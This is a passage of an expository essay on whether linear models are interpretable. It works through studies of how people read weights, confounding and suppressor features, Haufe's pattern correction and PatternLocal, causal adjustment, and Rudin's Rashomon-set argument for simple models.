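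Whether the linear model had three or six non-zero weights made no significant difference. Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study suggest that this is because students took shortcuts. Some never calculated the sum, but remembered which features had large weights and whether each raised or lowered the total, then checked whether those features were high or low. Others did calculate, but ignored small contributions. These shortcuts often work for a yes-or-no answer, though one student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. They work less well for a price, which may be why the number of features mattered in the apartment experiments. The number of non-zero weights is therefore a reasonable guide to readability only for some tasks.

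Hiding the rules significantly lowered people's accuracy, but hiding the weights did not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that weights are easier to learn than rules. A simple calculation of explanation utility from these trials would rate the rules for mushrooms at about 15 percentage points and the weights close to zero, even if people had learned the weights well enough to predict without seeing them. But participants also saw the network's answer after every prediction, so they may have learned from those answers rather than from the weights.

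The study probably underrates linear predictors, because its linear model agreed with the network in only 90% of cases. A participant could read the weights perfectly and still be wrong about the network. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment with artificial time series, people predicted little better than chance when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct. Someone who reads the weights of an actual linear predictor does not have this problem. The same paper cautions that prediction tasks measure only one part of understanding. A person may have a good idea of why a model behaves as it does and still predict it wrongly.

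Experience may also help. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that 25 volunteers, ranging from novices to experts, got 83% of their answers to five warm-up questions right with a more flexible relative of the additive model. The group was small, and everyone saw this model before the additive model, so the two can't be compared fairly.

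### Experts and small logistic models

People trained in machine learning can still misread a model's weights. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan, with 101 people invited and the answers of 36 analysed. Each question gave the intercept and two weights of a small logistic model, plus one input and its output. Participants had to say whether the output would rise or fall when one feature changed, and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On the size of the change, "don't know" was the most common answer and few answers were correct.

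For each logistic model, participants also answered the same questions about a second model, which replaced the S-shaped curve with three straight pieces:

probability = 1/2 + (b + w1x1 + ... + wnxn) / 5.2

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number 5.2 makes the straight pieces fit the curve as closely as possible in terms of squared error. Participants could see the weights after the division, so each weight was the change in probability per unit of its feature. Most answers about the size of the change were now correct. The improvement over the logistic version was between 23 and 50 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval), compared with 3 to 16 points for the direction, which people can read from a weight's sign in both versions. Yet when asked which version was easier, most participants said neither. Thirteen chose the straight version and one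 chose the logistic.

The experimenters did not tell participants what kind of model they were seeing. Multiplying the weight by the change in the feature gives the right answer for the straight-line model and the wrong one for the logistic model. The survey therefore shows that experts given bare weights cannot recover the curve from a few examples, but not that they would fail if they knew the model was logistic and had a calculator. This matters most for organisations that publish a model's weights and assume readers will know how to use them.

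The straight version also gives different predictions from the logistic model. In the straight version, a feature with a weight of 0.7 adds 0.7 / 5.2, or about 13 percentage points, wherever the result stays between 0 and 1. A person at 50% goes to 63%, close to the logistic model's 67%. But a person at 1% in the logistic model is at zero in the straight version, both before and after the change. Logistic probabilities below about 7% become 0, and those above about 93% become 1. On public credit data, Dervovic and colleagues found that this barely affected how well the models ranked applicants. On one group of loan datasets, however, about 80% of the predictions from some models became 0 or 1. A lender could not use such predictions to tell a 2% risk from a 6% risk, because both would be 0.

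### What people want from an explanation

Someone who can predict a model's outputs perfectly may still find that it gives poor explanations. In his textbook, Molnar concludes that linear models do not create the best explanations, based on two standards that also appear in Miller's survey: a good explanation makes a relevant comparison and lists only a few causes.

His first concern is the comparison. Contributions measured from the intercept of the blood-pressure formula explain why a woman's prediction differs from that of a newborn who eats no salt, and nobody is likely to ask that. Molnar suggests centring the features on their averages, here 40 years and 6 grams:

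predicted blood pressure = 122 + 0.5 × (age − 40) + 2 × (salt − 6)

The predictions stay the same, but for a 50-year-old who eats 8 grams, the contributions now equal the Shapley values of 5 and 4. The average person may not exist either, but is a more sensible comparison than the newborn.

A defender of linear models can add that a linear predictor lets us compare any two people. If this 50-year-old asks why her prediction is higher than that of her sister, who is 45 and eats 5 grams of salt, subtraction gives a difference of 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 8.5 mmHg, with 2.5 from age and 6 from salt. When features interact, the difference between two people does not divide so neatly among the features. This objection therefore applies to how people usually write the formula rather than to linear form itself.

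Molnar's second concern is that a linear model lists every feature, when people want a short answer. Again, someone can select from the list. The official commentary on American credit law describes a method that deals with both concerns by reporting an applicant's largest shortfalls from the average. Selection works well when a few contributions are much larger than the rest, but in the model with 10,000 features, a short answer could leave out most of the reasons. A sparse model gives short answers that leave nothing out, but the analyst has to change the model to get them, which may make it less accurate.

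Molnar credits linear models with simple, general explanations, but says these are truthful only to the extent that a linear equation fits the relationship between the features and the outcome. That condition applies only to explanations of the outcome, because the weights always describe accurately how the model computes its prediction.

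## When a weight measures an effect in the world

People usually read a weight wj as the change in y per unit of xj, with the other features held fixed. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) defines it more carefully, as the amount the output should change when the feature rises by one unit. This is always true of a linear predictor's output ŷ, but whether it is true of y depends on facts that the formula does not contain.

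One difficulty is that the other features may not stay fixed when one changes. A formula fitted to a survey compares people who happen to have the same values of those features, but a patient who changes her diet may change some of them too, just as the loan applicant would have to change employers to earn more.

A weight equals the total effect of a feature on the outcome only if the formula includes enough features to remove confounding and leaves out anything the feature itself affects. The effect also has to be the same for everyone. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, points out that ordinary regression assumes this, because it gives a treatment one weight for all combinations of the other features.

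### Confounders and mediators

Suppose that each gram of salt a day raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg and each daily alcoholic drink raises it by 3. Drinkers also eat saltier food, one extra gram per drink. If we measure everything from its average, with x for salt, u for drinks and y for pressure, then

x = u + noise

y = 2x + 3u

Let u and the noise be independent, each with variance 1. An analyst who knows both features will recover the weights 2 and 3. If the survey did not cover alcohol, she can use only salt, and the best-fitting weight is the covariance of salt and pressure divided by the variance of salt. (Covariance is the average product of two quantities, each measured from its own average.) The variance of salt is 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, so the weight is 3.5.

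The extra 1.5 comes from alcohol. People who eat one gram more salt also have half a drink more, on average, which adds 1.5 mmHg. The 3.5 is the right number for predicting a stranger's blood pressure from her salt intake alone. But a patient who eats one gram less salt and drinks as much as before will lower her pressure by only 2 mmHg.

Adding a feature can also make a weight misleading. Salt causes the body to retain fluid, and the fluid raises blood pressure. A variable that carries part of an effect in this way is a mediator. In a second invented example, with m for retained fluid,

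m = 0.5x + noise

y = x + 2m

A formula that predicts blood pressure from salt and retained fluid gives salt a weight of 1 and fluid a weight of 2. Salt's weight is its direct effect, the difference in pressure between people who eat one gram more or less salt but retain the same amount of fluid. A person who eats one more gram also retains half a unit more fluid, so her pressure rises by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The analyst can find this total effect by leaving fluid out of the formula.

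The weight on salt may not even equal the direct effect if something else influences the mediator. Suppose that kidney trouble, v, which nobody has recorded, raises both retained fluid and blood pressure:

m = 0.5x + v + noise

y = x + 2m + 3v

If salt, kidney trouble and the noise are independent and each have a variance of 1, the best-fitting formula is 0.25x + 3.5m. Among people with the same amount of fluid, those who eat little salt are more likely to have kidney trouble, since something other than salt must account for the fluid. Kidney trouble raises their blood pressure, which makes salt look almost harmless. Retained fluid is a collider here, meaning a common effect of two causes, and comparing people with the same value of a collider creates a correlation between those causes. A formula with salt alone would give the correct total effect of 2, although it would predict blood pressure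 less accurately.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiology papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list a fitted model's weights in Table 2. In 2013, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all of those weights as comparable effects. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this reading fails because the model adjusts every feature for all the others, but a feature that confounds one effect may mediate another.

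Combining drinks, salt and fluid in one example shows the problem. Drinks increase salt intake as before, salt increases retained fluid, and

y = x + 2m + 3u

| Feature | Weight in the formula | Total effect on blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Retained fluid, m | 2 | 2 |
| Salt, x | 1 | 2 |
| Drinks, u | 3 | 5 |

A gram of salt has the same total effect as a unit of fluid. The formula predicts perfectly, but a reader might wrongly conclude from it that salt matters half as much. Each drink adds 3 mmHg directly and another 2 through the extra gram of salt.

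The analyst would need three formulas to get every total effect from a weight: the one above for fluid, one without fluid for salt, and one with drinks alone for drinks. *Reflection on modern methods* makes the same point about a study of whether starting chemotherapy raises the risk of blood clots. The weight on chemotherapy can estimate its total effect if the causal assumptions hold, but estimating another factor's effect generally requires another model. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, researchers should not interpret the weights on confounders at all, because the formula also includes the factor under study, which the confounders influence. The primer for stroke researchers adds that these weights are not worth reporting.

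A single list of weights gives each feature's total effect on the outcome only in special cases, such as when no feature affects another and no confounder is missing.

### A feature that cancels an error

A feature can have a large weight without affecting the outcome or even correlating with it. Suppose a cuff for measuring blood pressure reads too low by an amount that varies from day to day. A technician checks the error, x2, every morning. If y is a patient's true pressure, the cuff shows

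x1 = y − x2

The cuff's error doesn't depend on who comes to the clinic, so x2 is independent of y. The perfect predictor is x1 + x2, so both weights are 1. A reader who interpreted both weights as effects on y would wrongly conclude that a faulty cuff raises patients' blood pressure.

The error is a suppressor, a feature that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the same equation in abstract form and point out that the prediction is statistically independent of the suppressor, even though the suppressor has a nonzero weight. Here the error has a weight of 1, but if someone turns a screw so that the cuff reads one mmHg lower, x1 falls by 1, x2 rises by 1, and the prediction stays the same. The weight describes what happens when someone types a larger error into the formula and leaves the reading alone, whereas adjusting the cuff changes both.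 Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

They also describe a more realistic case. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while pressure normally rises with age. A good predictor of the disease then has to compare each patient's pressure with what is normal at her age. If normal pressure rises by half a mmHg per year, the formula might contain the terms

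pressure − 0.5 × age

The disease is equally common at all ages. The weight on age is negative because the formula subtracts the part of the pressure that age explains, not because ageing protects people from the disease.

### Two features with correlated noise

Suppressors can also arise when no feature measures an error directly. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, discusses them in brain recordings, where sensors pick up overlapping signals. The paper mentions a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. Large weights could mislead her by pointing to a place that only helps to cancel noise.

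Their example has two classes, coded as z = 1 and z = −1 and equally common. The first feature contains the class plus noise, and the second contains only noise:

x1 = z + h1

x2 = h2

The two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and we can set their correlation at 0.8. The best linear classifier uses x2 to estimate the noise in x1 and subtracts the estimate. For each unit of x2, the expected noise in x1 is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01. The classifier therefore decides by the sign of x1 − 1.01x2. If we rescale the weights so their squares add up to 1, as Haufe and colleagues do, they become 0.70 and −0.71.

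So the irrelevant feature gets the slightly larger weight. This ranking depends on units, like any ranking of raw weights. If the analyst normalises both features, the relevant feature gets the larger weight, about 0.94 compared with −0.50. The size of the irrelevant feature's weight also depends on the correlation between the two noises. If that correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.8, its raw weight would be only about a quarter the size of the relevant feature's. It is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

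The classifier misclassifies about 3% of cases with both features, and would misclassify about 13% with x1 alone. A common test of whether a feature matters is to remove it and measure the loss in accuracy. By this test x2 is important, even though x2 alone predicts the class no better than chance. A reader might therefore mistake the test result for evidence that x2 on its own carries information about the class.

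### The pattern correction

The 2014 paper's remedy is to ask how each feature varies with the model's output. For a linear predictor with one output, this gives feature j the score

aj = Cov(xj, ŷ) = Σk wk Cov(xj, xk)

The researchers call the list of scores a pattern. In matrix form, it is a = ΣX w, where ΣX contains the covariances of the features and w the weights. For the cuff, the prediction equals the true pressure, and the error is independent of that. The sum gives the same answer:

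a2 = 1 × Cov(x2, x1) + 1 × Var(x2) = −Var(x2) + Var(x2) = 0

The score of the cuff's reading is the variance of the true pressure, so only the feature that carries information gets a positive score. In the example with two classes, the variance of x1 is 1.8, since the class itself adds 1 to the variance of the noise. The variance of x2 is 0.5, and the covariance is about 0.51. Therefore

a1 = 0.70 × 1.8 − 0.71 × 0.51 ≈ 0.90

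a2 = 0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0

The second result is exactly zero without rounding.

When a formula is fitted by least squares, the errors y − ŷ cannot correlate with any feature, because the analyst could then reduce them by changing that feature's weight. So Cov(xj, ŷ) = Cov(xj, y), and the pattern is just each feature's covariance with the outcome, which the analyst could have calculated without fitting a formula. Patterns contain more information about the model itself when the analyst has used another fitting method, such as one that penalises large weights, because the model's output can then differ systematically from the best linear prediction.

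Brain researchers have found that the correction can change their conclusions. Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 measures of how strongly pairs of brain regions act together. The raw weights of their linear model pointed to different brain systems than the corrected scores and simple correlations with age did. The corrected scores and the correlations agreed partly because the correction brings the scores close to simple correlations.

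In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* (2026), Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues applied the same formula to linear classifiers that distinguished children with dyslexia from typical readers. They recorded 77 participants during two visual tasks and tested whether removing the task-related signal from the data changed which brain connections appeared to matter. For connections shared by both versions of the data, the corrected scores were almost identical, correlating at 0.98 for one task and 1.00 for the other. The scores were therefore stable, but this can't show that dyslexia caused the differences in the brain.

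### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the lesson of the suppressor into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the outcome:

ej indicates importance ⇒ xj and y are statistically dependent

Here ej is the score of feature j. In the examples above, the pattern correction meets the requirement, but the raw weights and several methods used to explain networks do not. One of these methods is LIME, which fits a linear formula to a network's behaviour near one case. Haufe and colleagues argue that attribution methods that don't meet the requirement cannot reliably help people check models, make discoveries or find where to intervene.

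Haufe and colleagues also apply the criticism to models that people call interpretable. The best linear predictor in each of their examples is unique, so an analyst who wants the most accurate formula has to give the suppressor a weight. Additive models have the same problem. Sparse models leave fewer features to investigate, but a remaining feature may still be a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple trained model unambiguously without knowing the causal structure of its training data. They also think the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading, since simplicity does not provide this knowledge.

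The conclusion about linear models seems right, but the property has a weakness of its own. It can exclude a real cause. Suppose that salt raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg per gram, each weekly hour of exercise lowers it by 4, and people who exercise eat more salt to replace what they sweat out. With u now standing for exercise,

x = u + noise

y = 2x − 4u

If u and the noise again have variances of 1, the covariance of salt and blood pressure is 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. People who eat more salt have the same average blood pressure as people who eat less, because they also exercise more. A formula with both features gives salt its correct weight of 2. The pattern correction gives salt a score of zero, although eating one gram less would lower a person's blood pressure by 2 mmHg.

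Haufe and colleagues would class salt as a suppressor here because it is not associated with the outcome but is related to a feature that is. They also write that suppressors have no causal association with the outcome, which is false for salt. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a classic case of the same kind, in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients have the outcome, but treatment gets a non-zero weight once the regression includes sex.

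No statistic based on correlations could distinguish the two situations. If the true pressure and the cuff's error vary equally, the correlations among salt, exercise and blood pressure are the same as those among the cuff's error, its reading and the true pressure, apart from the sign of one feature. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, mention commonality analysis, which divides the variance that a formula explains into each feature's own share and the shares that features have in common. A negative common share may be a sign of suppression, but it is −50% in both examples.

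An exact cancellation is unlikely, and researchers who infer causes from data often assume that none occurs. But a near cancellation has almost the same consequence. If exercise lowered blood pressure by 3.8 mmHg instead of 4, the association would be 0.1 mmHg per gram of salt, a twentieth of the real effect. A pattern shows which features carry information about the outcome on their own, but someone deciding what to change may also need the weights.

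### PatternLocal

Neural networks have no single list of weights to correct. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern correction to them with a method called PatternLocal. PatternLocal starts with a linear formula, such as the one LIME produces, that approximates the network near one case. It then calculates how each feature varies with the formula's output among similar cases in the training data.

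A small example shows the steps. Two signals, s1 and s2, determine the class, which depends on whether they have the same sign. The features also contain a disturbance, d:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The third feature, x3, is a suppressor. A classifier can recover the product of the signals as (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). When s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 1, the slopes of this product with respect to the three features are 2, 1 and −1, so an explanation based on slopes would give the suppressor the same importance as the second feature. If the signals and the disturbance each have variance 1, the covariance of x3 with the local formula is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = 0, and the corrected scores are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but in a very small neighbourhood the features hardly vary together, and the scores would move back towards the slopes.

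Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images in which they knew which pixels mattered. One benchmark consists of 40,000 images of block shapes on a noisy background. In some versions, neighbouring pixels share noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal generally came closer to the true shapes than the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes appeared at random positions on a background of shared noise, simple edge-detection filters, which use no information about the network, did as well or better.

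The second benchmark has 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. The methods score regions of each scan, and the distance in the table measures how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions. The "top regions" score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share of scores outside lesions, top regions |
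|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal improves on LIME, the method it corrects, in all three columns. Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes between a blank image and the scan, does better than PatternLocal when all regions count. It also does better on average in the last column, which measures false positives most directly, although its results there vary greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal does better on distance only when the comparison is restricted to the top regions. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this restriction more realistic because people look mainly at the highest scores. Part of the error arises because PatternLocal and LIME used large regions, which a lesion rarely fills exactly. The results support the correction as a way to improve LIME, but not the paper's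 broader claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

### What the weights still show

A defender of linear predictors can accept these examples and reply, as Räz does to Lipton, that the weights still describe the model accurately. This reply supports the claim that people can read the model, but suppressors make reading it less useful for finding errors. The weight on the cuff's error would look as absurd to a doctor as the asthma rule did, and she might reject a perfect predictor because of it. Haufe and colleagues point out that experts cannot judge a model just by comparing its important features with their expectations.

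The same problem affects checks for discrimination. Suppose an employer's test underrates people who take it in their second language by 10 points, and a model predicts performance as

test score + 10 × second language

The large weight on language background corrects for a bias in the test, and without it the model would underrate these applicants. An auditor who sees the weight may suspect unequal treatment. Even if she reads it correctly, she needs to find out how the test works before she can say whether the model is fair.

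### Models that run from causes to measurements

One way to obtain weights that describe the world is to reverse the direction of the model. The cuff formula predicts the true pressure from the reading, so it runs from an effect back to its cause. A model in the other direction predicts the reading from the true pressure and the error:

reading = 1 × true pressure − 1 × error

Both of its weights are real effects. A rise in the patient's pressure raises the reading, and a rise in the error lowers it.

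Brain researchers call the two directions encoding and decoding. An encoding model predicts brain activity from features of a sound or picture, and a decoding model works out the sound or picture from the activity. In *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021) explain that researchers can interpret an encoding model's weights biologically, much like the brain's average response to a single event. A decoder's weights are informative, but researchers cannot interpret them the same way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) likewise warn that decoding models are not, in general, models of how the brain processes information.

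The direction of the model does not remove confounders, however. In ordinary speech, loudness, pitch and the beginnings of words tend to change together. If an encoding model leaves out one feature that affects the brain, its weights on the others will absorb part of the effect, just as the weight on salt absorbed part of the effect of alcohol. Experimenters have an advantage because they choose the sounds and can vary one feature separately. A model that predicts a cuff reading does not by itself give a doctor the true blood pressure she wants to know.

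### Experiments, causal diagrams and black boxes

If an experimenter randomises a feature, its weight can safely be read as a causal effect. In the first example, if a coin toss decides how much salt people eat, salt no longer depends on alcohol. The covariance of salt and blood pressure is then twice the variance of salt, so a formula with salt alone gives the correct weight of 2, even if nobody recorded what the participants drank. The experiment does not justify a causal reading of the weights of other features.

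Without an experiment, an analyst can rely on a causal diagram if she has good reasons to believe it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains Pearl's back-door criterion, which identifies the other features to include when studying the effect of one feature. None of these other features may be an effect of the feature under study. Together, they must block every path between that feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature. In the example with drinks, salt and fluid, an analyst who studies salt should therefore include drinks and exclude fluid. If the relationships are also linear, the weight on salt is its total effect.

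A black box can give a causal effect under the same assumptions about the diagram. The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie drew attention to this in connection with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. *Random forest versus logistic regression* gives the calculation for any model f. If zi stands for the other features of person i in a dataset of N people, the height of the plot at x is

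(1/N) Σi f(x, zi)

To make a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets the feature to x for everybody, leaves each person's other features as they are, and averages the predictions. This calculation has the same form as the adjustment formula for interventions. If the other features meet the back-door criterion and the model predicts accurately for the resulting combinations of features, the plot shows how intervening on the feature affects the outcome. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes this use of the plots for systems whose causal diagram is known.

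The survey on aspirin, colds and headaches shows that a black box can even do better than a linear predictor. A neural network that reproduced the headache rates of all four groups would predict an average rate of 14% with aspirin for everyone and 23% without, so its plot would show the correct reduction of nine points. The linear predictor that fits the survey best is

predicted probability of a headache = 0.11 − 0.11 × aspirin + 0.53 × cold

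The linear formula's weight on aspirin implies a reduction of 11 points in the headache rate, which overstates the average effect even though the formula includes the only confounder, having a cold. Aspirin lowers the rate by 25 points among people with colds and by 5 points among everyone else, and a single weight cannot express both effects. Least squares produces a weighted average of the two that counts people with colds more heavily than their share of the population. An analyst could correct this by adding the product of aspirin and cold as a third feature and averaging the predictions in the same way as for the network.

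Both models depend on the assumption that colds are the only confounder. The linear form only makes the answer quicker to find, because the network has to make 2,000 predictions, one with aspirin and one without for each of the 1,000 people surveyed.

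## Whether simple models give the clearest quantitative explanations

A quantitative explanation has to state how much one thing changes with another, for which cases, and with what error. Linear predictors easily meet this standard for explanations of their own output, because each weight holds exactly in every case. Explanations of the world are harder. For example, the best linear formula for the headache survey gives aspirin a single precise effect that is wrong both for people with colds and for everyone else.

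The error also needs careful interpretation, because an analyst can know an average difference precisely and still predict individuals badly. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021) illustrate this in *Putting Psychology to the Test* with data from Many Labs, which repeated 13 classic psychology experiments at many sites. They predicted each participant's answer from experimental group alone and measured R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for. In one experiment, people saw an unrealistically high or low number before they estimated the height of Mount Everest. R² was 0.57 for both the participants used to fit the model and new ones. In another, people imagined that they had either paid for a football ticket or received it free, and rated how likely they were to go to the game on a freezing day. R² was 0.02 for the participants used to fit the model and −0.02 for new ones.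 A negative value means that giving everyone the same average answer would have been more accurate.

Both effects were highly statistically significant, and both formulas are about as simple as a formula can be. A psychologist could report either weight equally clearly, but only the first would help her predict what a given person will do.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman made a similar complaint in a 2001 essay on two cultures of statistical modelling. In one, analysts build data models. They assume a process that generated the data, often a linear one, estimate its weights, and interpret the weights as facts about that process. In the other, analysts build algorithmic models, such as Breiman's own random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. These analysts care about accuracy on new cases and make no claim about how the data arose. Breiman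 favoured the second culture. He thought hundreds of published articles had claimed to prove something from a statistically significant weight when nobody had checked whether a linear model fitted the data.

Breiman argued that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Two statisticians can each fit a model that passes every standard check and still reach different conclusions about how nature works. Breiman also believed that accurate models usually have to be complicated, so analysts must choose between accuracy and simplicity. He called this the Occam dilemma.

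Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect removes the dilemma, because if a dataset allows many good models, some of them are probably simple.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

Here F is the family of models under consideration and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate.

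Rudin argues from noisy outcomes, such as deaths from pneumonia or unpaid loans, which can differ between people with identical features. Noise makes flexible models perform worse on new cases because they fit accidents of the sample. Analysts respond by using less flexible models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The models that perform about equally well form the Rashomon set, and a large one contains whole neighbourhoods of functions. The neighbourhood of a wiggly curve includes smoother curves, and if it is big enough, some of them are simple enough to read.

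Noise can hide how much accuracy a simple model loses. Suppose that half of a hospital's pneumonia patients have a 10% risk of death and the other half have a 12% risk, depending on a complicated combination of features. A model that predicts each patient's risk perfectly still has an average squared error of about 0.098, because nobody can tell which patients in each group will die. A model that predicts 11% for everyone has an error only 0.0001 higher. Even a test on several thousand patients could easily miss the difference.

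Rudin states that the argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones. Image recognition fails the first condition because the image itself determines the correct label, such as whether it contains a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in image recognition and language processing. Her claim concerns noisy outcomes, mainly in tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature.

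Much of Rudin's evidence comes from individual projects. Starting in 2007, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could also comment on the logistic models, which helped the team find faults in the data and make the predictions more accurate. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, described a similar experience in his published comment on Breiman's essay. His models with 27 to 36 features all performed equally well on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

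In *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling*, van der Sluis and van den Broek (2025) list earlier comparisons in which regression models also matched more complex ones at predicting disease, reoffending and success at college. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of simplicity in general, but agree that there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better. The pneumonia project is a partial exception, since logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the neural networks on one of its datasets. So an analyst has good reason to try a simple model on noisy tabular data, but she still has to measure how much accuracy, if any, it loses.

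Rudin's argument also gives linear predictors only limited support, because it is a case for readable models, and linear predictors are only sometimes the best of them. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes decision trees that a computer has optimised as a whole and additive models with curves. One of her headings is "Linear Models are Too Simple", and she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which a straight-line effect of age would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. In her view, Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and the trees that his own 1984 algorithm grew by rules of thumb.

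### Measuring the trade-off

An earlier attempt to put numbers on the trade-off came from Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*. They start from the idea that people take in a linear model one weight at a time. Each step changes one weight and produces an intermediate formula with its own prediction error, ck. A path of K steps then gets the score

L = γc1 + γ²c2 + ... + γ^K cK

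where a lower score means a more interpretable path. If γ is large, the score favours formulas with few weights. If γ is small, it favours paths whose first steps already predict well.

Their example estimates a child's age from height and weight, both normalised and strongly correlated with each other:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

This formula has a mean squared error of 0.25. But a reader who starts with the second term alone has a formula that predicts heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than the 2.04 from predicting the average age for everyone. Starting with the first term gives an error of 1.13. Another path starts with the best formula for height alone, which has an error of 0.42, and then adds weight without changing the height coefficient, for a final error of 0.39. With γ = 1, this second path scores 0.42 + 0.39 = 0.81, and the height-first path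 to the more accurate formula scores 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38. With γ = 10 the order reverses, because the second path scores about 43 and the path to the more accurate formula about 36. Two formulas with two coefficients each can differ in clarity, and which one is clearer depends on how much the reader cares about the accuracy of the first step.

Bertsimas and colleagues then applied the method to test scores from Californian schools. They began with a formula that used only the percentage of pupils with subsidised lunches and improved it in four steps.

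| Step | Change to the formula | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Subsidised lunches only, with a weight of −0.87 | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add the district's average income, with a weight of 0.23 | 0.122 |
| 2 | Change the weight on subsidised lunches to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add the percentage of English learners, with a weight of −0.18 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per student, with a weight of 0.07 | 0.097 |

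The lowest error that any linear formula could reach with all ten available features was 0.095. Stopping at four features raises the error by 0.002, and stopping at one raises it by 0.027. (The errors appear to be half the usual mean squared error, since with normalised data a single weight of −0.87 should leave an error of 1 − 0.87², or about 0.24. This does not affect the comparison.) These increases are small, but they are measured against a longer linear formula, and the study does not show how much accuracy a neural network might have added.

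Van der Sluis and van den Broek made that comparison for the difficulty of texts. They trained 166 neural networks and 120 generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, on 50,000 Wikipedia articles to tell easy ones from difficult ones. The networks were more accurate, as Breiman would have expected. The researchers then used the same models to predict how hard 30 readers found 18 newspaper articles. This time the best predictions came from linear models whose features measured properties such as word length and word frequency. These models also did better than an early version of ChatGPT, whose assessments had a correlation of 0.42 with the readers' ratings.

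The second result is encouraging for interpretable models, but 18 articles from one newspaper are a small sample. The most successful linear models also multiplied up to three features together, and they improved with more parameters. Van der Sluis and van den Broek acknowledge that the weights on such products are difficult to interpret directly. The study is better evidence for choosing features based on psychological research than for keeping formulas short.

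### Simple models in healthcare

Medicine has both kinds of problem, since hospitals keep noisy tables of patient records and collect many images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, therefore distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which uses regression models or decision trees, from a moderate form, which builds readable components into a deep network. He doubts the strong form can match deep networks at reading scans.

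Grote's main example of the moderate form is a network for breast X-rays that compares parts of each image with typical examples of tumour edges. The AUC was 0.91 for the radiologists and about 0.84 for the network. He notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have performed, so the example does not show how much the readable components lowered performance.

He also argues that benchmark scores can exaggerate what a hospital loses by choosing the simpler model. Some networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. These networks could fail at a hospital that labels or takes its images differently. A model that uses only medically relevant features may score lower on the benchmark but work better in practice.

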